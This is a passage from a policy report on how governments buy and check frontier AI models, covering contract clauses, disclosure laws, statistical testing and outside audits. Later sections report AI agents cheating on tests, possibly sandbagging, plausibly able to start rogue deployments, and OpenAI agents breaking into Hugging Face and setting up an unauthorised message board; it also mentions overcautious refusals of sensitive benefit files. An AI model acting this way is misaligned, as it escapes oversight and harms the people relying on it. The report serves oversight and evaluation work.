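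GSA has good reasons to keep the clause narrow. Agencies will use it for thousands of ordinary purchases, and it would be unreasonable to make them investigate a developer's safeguards against pandemics each time. But GSA could collect evidence of those safeguards once for each developer and share it, as Swedish regions do with factory audits, without lengthening every contract.

### The White House memoranda

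Some of GSA's requirements come from an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. The memorandum requires agencies to protect their data, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, prefer American AI, and plan how to test and monitor what they buy. It exempts national security systems.

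Under a companion memorandum, M-25-21, agencies have extra duties when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. For a benefits system, these include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. These duties resemble human rights due diligence more closely than any other part of the American rules. They fall on the agency, so it needs contract terms that require the vendor to supply the necessary information.

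OMB's December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, concerns political bias. It follows President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* explains that agencies must therefore get enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies. At a minimum, they should receive the vendor's acceptable use policy, a system card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including information about training and evaluations, but should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

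This means OMB has already accepted that a buyer may ask how a developer trained and tested a model, though it has asked mostly about politics. System cards often include results for dangerous capabilities, so an agency may receive them anyway, but M-26-04 sets no standard for deciding whether they are good enough. OMB could fairly easily extend its request to cover those results.

The principles have proved hard to put into a contract. GSA's March draft required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The final clause instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the model prioritises accuracy and objectivity and indicates uncertainty. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. Tillipman told FedScoop that the changes from the draft showed how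 unworkable the original requirement was. A future clause on dangerous capabilities could fail in the same way if it demanded a "safe" model without specifying which tests or results would satisfy it.

### Europe, Chile and Britain

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI cover how a supplier builds a system in more detail. Public procurement specialists supported by the European Commission developed the clauses from terms the city of Amsterdam used, and published an update in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as many used to decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems.

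Under the full version, the supplier must have a process for finding and reducing foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must repeat it throughout the system's life. It must also manage the quality of the training data, supply technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and cooperate with audits. The supplier therefore has to examine risks to a claimant's right not to suffer discrimination before delivery. GSA's clause requires no equivalent process.

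The European clauses are voluntary and don't cover matters such as payment and liability, so a buyer has to attach them to a contract that does. They also suit a purpose-built system better than a general-purpose model. A company that builds a benefits tool on a rented frontier model can test the tool, but it can't document training data it has never seen. The AI Act helps a little by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on those models, which the companies can then pass on to the buyer. But auditing the supplier won't give the buyer access to the developer's records.

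Chile has made it easier for agencies to adopt terms that protect people. ChileCompra, the national procurement agency, worked with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez on standard tender documents for data science and AI projects. The documents include requirements on personal data, transparency, explainability and discrimination, and agencies adapt them to each project. The Comptroller General, who checks the legality of government decisions, has approved the standard text in advance, so an agency that uses it can avoid a separate legal review. This gives officials a reason to choose it. But the documents mostly suit projects in which a supplier builds something for the agency. A developer that sells the same model to millions of customers has less reason to accept one agency's specifications.

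Britain relies more on guidance. Its *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, advises government departments to involve procurement specialists early and to understand a system's limits before using it. A policy note from the same month, PPN 017, suggests questions that buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI, including in the proposed service. It also warns buyers to stop bidders from training AI on confidential government information. Central government departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools they use. This flexibility is useful because models change quickly, but if a department never asks the suggested questions, they create no obligations for the vendor.

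| Terms | Legal force | Documents | Testing or audit | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Binding as part of the contract | Compliance records; testing methods on request | Automated tests of the service in use | Suspension or termination; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |
| M-25-22 | Binding on US agencies | Chosen by the agency | Agency must plan testing and monitoring | Set by the contract |
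| M-26-04 | Binding on US agencies | Use policy, system card or similar, user guidance | Agency may request evaluation results | Set by the contract, including removal costs |
| EU model clauses, full version | Optional until put in a contract | Technical documentation and instructions | Supplier must cooperate with audits | Mostly left to the main contract |
| Chilean tender terms | Binding once used in a tender | Chosen by the agency, with standard topics | Measures adapted to the project | Set by the tender documents |
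| British guidance | Mostly advice | Suggested questions for bidders | Recommended | Set by the contract |

### Should contracts do the work of legislation?

Some critics would prefer elected lawmakers to settle these questions. Unlike a contract, a law can bind developers that never sell to the government and give people rights they can enforce in court. Officials can change contract terms without a vote, and a new administration could withdraw GSA's clause as quickly as this one introduced it.

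The clause's history gives this objection considerable support. In March, GSA proposed barring vendors from refusing lawful government requests because of their own policies, which could have removed important safeguards without a decision by Congress. GSA dropped the idea after companies objected, but might not have if they had wanted the business more than the safeguards.

The final text still allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told FedScoop that she doesn't know exactly what this phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike, and wants requirements that contractors and the reasonably educated public can understand. If a legislature wrote a similarly vague rule, courts and the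 public could use the debate and vote to help interpret it.

The main argument for contracts is that they can take effect sooner than laws. GSA went from a first draft to a binding clause in about seven months, including two public consultations. The European Union's due diligence directive will have taken about five years to get from adoption to compliance. An agency about to use a model on benefit claims can't wait for a law, and signing a contract with no protections in the meantime would be irresponsible.

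Lawmakers can also decide what the contracts should contain. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Congress told OMB to develop ways for AI contracts to protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and to consider how to secure training data and algorithms against misuse. GSA's clause does much more to protect government data than to secure the model itself, so Congress could ask for contract terms on model security without first regulating every developer.

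## What can a buyer check for itself?

An agency with an ordinary account can learn a good deal about a frontier model by trying it on the agency's own work and reading what the developer has published. Neither requires new laws or better contract terms. Trials measure common mistakes well but are poor at ruling out rare ones. The agency can learn more about dangerous capabilities from the published documents, but there it relies on the developer's own account.

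### Errors on the agency's own cases

The welfare ministry in the earlier example tested its model on old claims settled on appeal. People who appeal are not typical claimants, so the test also needs a random sample of other claims that caseworkers have decided afresh. If the model gets 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen claims wrong, the best estimate of its error rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. For a ministry with 200,000 claims a year, that range means 2,400 to 6,200 mistakes a year.

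Comparing groups takes many more claims. Suppose the model makes mistakes on 2% of claims from most people and 3% of claims from disabled people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the ministry would need about 3,800 claims from each group. It may not have that many from a small group, such as speakers of a minority language. In that case, it can make pairs of files that differ in only one respect, such as the claimant's name, and see whether the model's suggestion changes. This needs fewer files, but it finds only the kinds of bias the ministry thought to test for.

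Equal accuracy can also hide discrimination. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. It is wrong equally often about black and white people, but when it is wrong, it overestimates the risk for black people and underestimates it for white people. Similarly, the benefits model could make 50 mistakes per 1,000 claims in each of two groups, and so be 95% accurate for both, but wrongly refuse 40 claims in one group and only 10 in the other. The ministry should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

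The ministry should also check how often the model refuses legitimate work. Benefit files describe suicide attempts, drug use and domestic violence, and an overcautious model might refuse to summarise them, which would delay the claims of people in serious trouble. Officials can measure this by running a sample of such files through the model. They can also test requests that the model should refuse, such as a caseworker asking it to invent a reason to reject a claim.

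The ministry can learn much less about dangerous capabilities from refusals. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the ministry knows only that the safeguards worked against that wording. It doesn't know what a more persistent user could get, or what the model could do without its safeguards. Outsiders need privileged access to study the model properly without them. If the model did answer, a benefits official probably couldn't tell whether the answer was correct.

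Good test results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Zick and colleagues imagine a tumour detection system that starts receiving scans of younger patients after doctors lower the recommended screening age. A change in benefit rules, or a recession that brings in a different kind of claimant, could have the same effect, so the ministry should also repeat its tests after such events. Models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

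### What a clean test can rule out

Some failures, such as putting one claimant's medical history in a letter to another, are so serious that an agency wants the model almost never to make them. Even if this doesn't happen in *n* tests, the failure rate could be above zero, since a rare failure might not have come up.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually rule out any rate that would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large. So after 300 tests without a failure, the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100. It needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

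If government staff use the model a million times a month, even a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 would produce nearly 100 failures in an average month. The real number might be zero, but the ministry can't tell which from the test. If a single failure turns up in testing, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the ministry would need more than 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the ministry makes 30,000 tests by rewording 300 files a hundred times each, and failures depend mostly on what is in the file, it learns little more than it would from 300 tests. The limit would then be closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 10,000.

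It also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the people checking the answers catch only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, or as many as 200 failures a month in the same example. Checking 30,000 answers carefully, at five minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The ministry could use another model for most of the checking, but it would first have to measure how many failures that model misses.

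Finally, the calculation assumes that the model stays the same and that nobody is trying to make it fail. After an update, the agency has to test again, at least for the failures the update could affect. A malicious user keeps trying requests until one works and can then repeat it, so their requests aren't a random sample. The 3/*n* rule is therefore useful for accidents but nearly useless for sabotage, and it doesn't help with catastrophes because an agency can't accept even one.

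### Is it still the same model?

These results apply only to the model that the agency tested. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and a reseller could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one. The agency can't confirm which model it is using by asking the model its name, since a provider can instruct it to give any name.

Comparing two answers to the same question doesn't settle it either, because language models choose words partly at random. The agency has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two collections of answers could have come from the same source. The agency repeatedly sends the same set of prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service it is paying for. It then measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions where two answers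 have the same character.

If the service runs the same model that produced the trusted answers, one of its answers should resemble a trusted answer about as closely as two trusted answers resemble each other. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 between trusted answers, 0.40 between answers from the service, and 0.30 between one of each. The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.20. Identical models should give roughly zero. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the agency pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.20 or more, the service is probably running something different.

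When the researchers tried this on 31 companies' services running Meta's open-weight Llama models, 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. A company might have compressed the model to run it more cheaply or changed its settings, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. But an agency would want to know about those changes too, because they can affect the answers.

Newer tests are very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses only 250 requests, 50 for each of five prompts. It covers all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. On average, the test clearly separated these substitutions from honest service, even between models of the same family. But these were complete replacements, and a dishonest reseller might divert only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports using a few hundred requests, which cost cents in total, to detect a service that sent 10%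 of its traffic to another model. It also kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest services tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests diverted to other models from the returned text alone.

The agency still needs something to compare the service with. It can run its own copy of an open-weight model, but most of the leading models aren't open-weight. For those, the best it can do is record answers from the developer's service on the day it approves the model, then compare later answers with them. This would show that something had changed, and the agency could ask the contractor about it without waiting for the notice that GSA's clause requires. The comparison wouldn't show that the approved model was the one the developer had tested for its system card.

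A determined cheat could also defeat many of these tests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on outputs are often weak against realistic substitution. A reseller that recognised the test prompts could send those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one, much as a factory puts out fire extinguishers on the day of an audit. The agency should therefore vary its prompts and make them look like ordinary work. It could get stronger evidence if the provider disclosed the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) explains that sharing the seed makes the output almost fully predictable, so a substitution would be hard to hide. But this check also requires a trusted copy of the model.

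Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year if the agency ran it daily. The agency should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

### What developers have to publish

For dangerous capabilities and the developer's own security, an agency mostly has to rely on documents. It can check whether the system card states which version was tested, and whether that is the version on offer, which dangers the developer tested for, who did the testing, and what the results were. It can then compare the results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework. If the developer promised stronger safeguards above a certain score and reports a higher score, the agency should find out whether those safeguards exist. These checks can't show whether the developer tried hard enough to find the danger or left out an embarrassing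 result.

Until recently, developers published these documents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) changed that when it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new or substantially changed model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

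The developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full document for five years. A government buyer can therefore ask for the unredacted version. The developer can't claim that producing it would be a burden, because it already exists, but could still refuse to hand it over.

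SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A published framework therefore now has some legal weight. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as large.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. That definition leaves out wrongly refused benefits, as most safety frameworks do. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for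 sharing models. SB 53 didn't cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An agency that saw no incident in the public record could easily have concluded, wrongly, that none had happened.

The incident reports are confidential, and so are the summaries that large developers send the state, normally every three months, about risks from using their models internally. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report, but it will combine the incidents and leave out the names, so a buyer comparing two developers would learn very little from it.

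SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency that demands secrecy about a model could therefore reduce what everyone else can learn about it, including state agencies buying from the same company. The agency's lawyers should check for such a conflict before adding a confidentiality term.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also register with a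 new state office, which will publish a list of registered developers (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). An official can quickly check whether a developer is on that list, but a listing shows only that the developer filed the form.

New York's office may, at its discretion, share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, so a purchasing agency could ask to see them. California allows something similar for the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Neither state has to grant such a request, and an agency that rejected a bidder because of a secret report might have trouble defending the decision in court. But it could at least use the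 report to decide what to ask the bidder.

The European Union collects more information but publishes less of it. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before release (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The public may get only a summary of the safety report, and only where publishing one is necessary to deal with the risks.

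A public authority that builds its own benefits tool on a rented model and runs it under its own name may also have access to the documentation for companies that build on a model, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and cannot enforce them until August 2027 for older ones (Hill, 2025, in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

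| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What anyone can read | What stays with officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In effect | Safety framework; risk summaries for each new model, with redactions | Incident reports; assessments of internal use |
| New York, RAISE | In effect from 1 January 2027 | The same, and a list of registered developers | The same, but shareable with other government bodies |
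| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable for new models; from August 2027 for older ones | A summary of the training data; sometimes summaries of safety documents | Full safety reports and technical documentation |

None of these laws guarantees that the documents are accurate. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as trusting developers to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to check them. They think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. California and New York require developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators. Illinois goes further and requires outside review, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains.

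### Ratings of frameworks and promises

An agency that lacks time to read every framework can consult independent reviews. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered public documents and surveyed the companies until 3 June. Seven academics and other experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

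Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with only a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)). For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and every other company got a D or lower. The reviewers criticized even the fuller frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, they couldn't tell which body could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

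The index does not grade developers separately on keeping promises, but its findings on the subject are discouraging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases making the pause depend on what competitors do. The previous edition, in December 2025, had already concluded that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). A framework gives a buyer limited protection if the developer can rewrite it before it becomes inconvenient.

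A buyer can save each version of a developer's framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, so the buyer can compare versions to see which commitments disappeared and judge whether the reasons were convincing. The buyer could also ask the developer to follow the version in force when the contract was signed, at least for the model being bought.

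These grades are expert opinions, and an agency shouldn't treat them as measurements. The institute has long argued for stricter control of AI, and some reviewers are well known for their warnings about it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of an A and an F. The reviewers also graded companies, not models. Mistral failed partly because it had published no full safety framework, but a small Mistral model could be less dangerous than a far more capable model from a company with a better grade. The index is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses to ask about than for setting a minimum score in a tender.

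### What certificates cover

Vendors also like to answer safety questions with a certificate. Officials will probably see ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 most often. Both can be worth having, but neither shows that a model is safe.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certified company has convinced an outside auditor that it has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own performance. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or name a dangerous capability that would stop a release. The auditor can confirm that the company has a process for assessing harm to benefit claimants, but doesn't repeat the assessment to check the result.

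A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls over its customers' data. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountant might check that former employees promptly lost access to the company's systems. Such controls matter to a ministry uploading medical records, but a company with good access controls could still supply a model that gives claimants bad advice.

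Before giving either document much weight, the agency should check which products and offices it covers, what problems the auditor found, and whether the report leaves out the cloud provider that runs the model. A reseller's certificate may not cover the developer. In both cases, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced badly misleading reports in Gujarat.

### Who will do the checking?

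All this takes people who understand both AI and the agency's work, and few agencies have many of them. Zick and colleagues studied two official checklists for buying AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum, and interviewed officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They compare such a checklist to a pilot's pre-flight checklist, which helps an expert remember everything but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane.

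Zick and colleagues also asked a Harvard research group to find ways for a vendor to follow the World Economic Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. The group found this easy. A vendor could say that its system was too complex to explain, when a simpler one might have worked as well. Or it could supply the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data for a vaccine programme, but leave out how many had weak immune systems. An official who didn't know what was missing would accept both answers. Zick and colleagues fear that many assessments will depend on whether the vendor's answer is plausible rather than whether it is good enough.

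Some systems never reach an expert reviewer. One official described welfare case-management software that used AI to prioritise claims. Nobody had expected it to include AI when the purchase began, so the AI checks never started. A city's trial of parking cameras in a heavily policed neighbourhood cost too little to trigger the full procurement process. The need for expert review should therefore depend on how severely a system could harm people, not on its price or whether it is labelled as AI.

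Governments could share their experts, as Swedish regions share factory audits. One central unit could read each system card, save old versions of the safety frameworks, and keep the reference answers for identity tests. The welfare ministry would still have to test its own claims, because it knows its rules and claimants better than any central unit does. But it could borrow the test methods and someone to check the sample sizes.

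New York's law contains a promising way to pay for such a unit. Large developers must cover the running costs of the state's AI office in shares that the state sets, so the industry pays without choosing its own examiner. This resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment. However, hiring has lagged behind the legislation, and the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

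A shared unit of experts helps only if agencies consult it. Officials in countries with such units told Zick and colleagues that they struggled to get other agencies to ask for help, even though those agencies were buying only a few AI systems a year. A government could require consultation for purchases that might do severe harm. It should also publish the unit's conclusions where it can, because a mistake by the unit would spread to every agency that relied on it, and outside researchers might catch it.

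## What can outside evaluators establish inside a developer?

Even a government's AI experts can't tell from system cards whether a developer left out a bad result. To find out, an outsider has to see information that the developer doesn't publish. Government institutes already test some models before release, and non-profit research groups such as METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, have examined models that companies use only internally. Both have learned things that no customer could, but only about the subjects, periods and records that developers agreed to let them examine.

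### What each kind of access can show

Buyers and evaluators can both study a model's outputs, but an evaluator may get the model before release and with its safeguards removed. The evaluator can then measure how much the model could help with something dangerous, such as growing a pathogen. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the evaluator may not have found the best way to prompt the model, or the model may have done badly on purpose.

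Internal model data can help evaluators rule out that a model is failing tests on purpose. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this "chain of thought" from customers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had another AI review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of the model cheating. But the reasoning is poor evidence if training has taught the model to leave out anything suspicious. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR's conclusion thus depended partly on OpenAI's own attestations.

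An evaluator with access to training records could check some of those answers, because the records can show what data the developer used, which behaviour it rewarded, and which version it tested and when. It is harder to tell whether the records are complete. Suppose a developer hands over what it says are its files on every training run in a month, but those runs account for only 900,000 of the 1 million hours of chip time it paid for. The evaluator should then ask about the other 100,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the allocation of computing power among the information that auditors should receive.

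Interviews and minutes of meetings can reveal how a developer made its decisions. The files might show that a safety test finished on Tuesday and that an executive approved the release on Wednesday, but probably only an interview would reveal that the safety team had asked for two more weeks. An evaluator needs this kind of evidence to judge whether the developer really lets its safety staff delay a product.

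An evaluator with access to a developer's security systems can check who is able to copy the model's weights. The evaluator can also try to steal the weights and see whether anyone notices. If the attempt fails, the weights are probably safe from ordinary criminals, though perhaps not from a foreign intelligence service. Developers can reasonably worry about showing outsiders their defences, but Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms.

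### A proposal for auditing developers

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and wider social harm such as addiction to chatbots.

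They want auditors to examine the whole company, not just the products it sells, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly comment on one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company.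 At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A government can therefore ask for a level 2 audit, but it can't yet get an audit that would make it certain a developer isn't lying. The levels would still help officials, who might otherwise treat a week of testing and a months-long investigation as equivalent because both are called audits.

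Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically conduct a thorough review of slow-changing matters such as management, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight. This would avoid the main weakness of the three-year certificates in American defence contracting.

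Governments could promote such audits by requiring them in procurement, especially in health and defence. They could also require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. One audit could serve many agencies. It would also support audits of resellers, because an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

The proposal has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that could get more work if governments required audits. A government should therefore get independent advice on how much auditing it needs, though this conflict of interest doesn't make the argument wrong. The framework is mainly for models whose weights the developer keeps private, so it would be less useful to an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

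### Whether developers follow their own rules

A compliance review is narrower and checks only whether a developer has followed its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

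Compliance is easier to check because the company has already written the rules. If a framework requires a test for biological weapons risks before each release, a reviewer can check whether the test was done and whether it came before the release. But if the framework doesn't say how thorough the test must be, a single afternoon of testing might comply.

An agency should want reviews of both compliance and adequacy, though not necessarily by the same people. A careful auditor with access to the files can judge compliance, but judging adequacy requires experts on biology, hacking or AI, who may disagree with one another. A vague framework also makes compliance hard to judge. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, the reviewer has to decide what is appropriate, which is a judgement about adequacy.

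### Tests by government institutes

The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test frontier models under voluntary agreements. The American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have been updated and remain in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

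Under these agreements, the institute can test models before and after release and do research with the developers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. NIST adds that developers often provide models with weaker safeguards or none. The institute can also test in classified settings, which gives it an advantage over private evaluators because officials who know how weapons programmes work can judge whether a model's advice is dangerous without publishing the answer.

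Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the American and British institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. But NIST announced no right to inspect a developer's security or training records, and no power to delay a release. The agreements are mostly about what a model can do, which is only part of what a buyer needs to know.

Voluntary access can also disappear quickly. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but it has since reversed that decision, according to a newspaper report summarised in The Straits Times'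 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers are now free to cooperate but don't have to. A British ministry that relied on the institute could thus have lost its best source of evidence because of another government's request.

Political pressure could make a government tester unreliable even though no developer pays it. Officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been informally reporting to a White House office at that office's request, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing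 AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, and an agency can't write a test into a contract if it isn't allowed to read it.

### METR's first look inside four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, and to private information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

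Each company got a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary, copied in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is much better than not knowing whether a company cut the worst findings.

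METR published this assessment before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A break-in differs from a rogue deployment, but both involve agents acting without their developer's knowledge. Outside evaluators therefore identified the general danger in advance, which is much more than the factory auditors did at Ali Enterprises or Rana Plaza, but their warning did not prevent the incident.

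### The investigation at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies how to control AI. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

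OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either.

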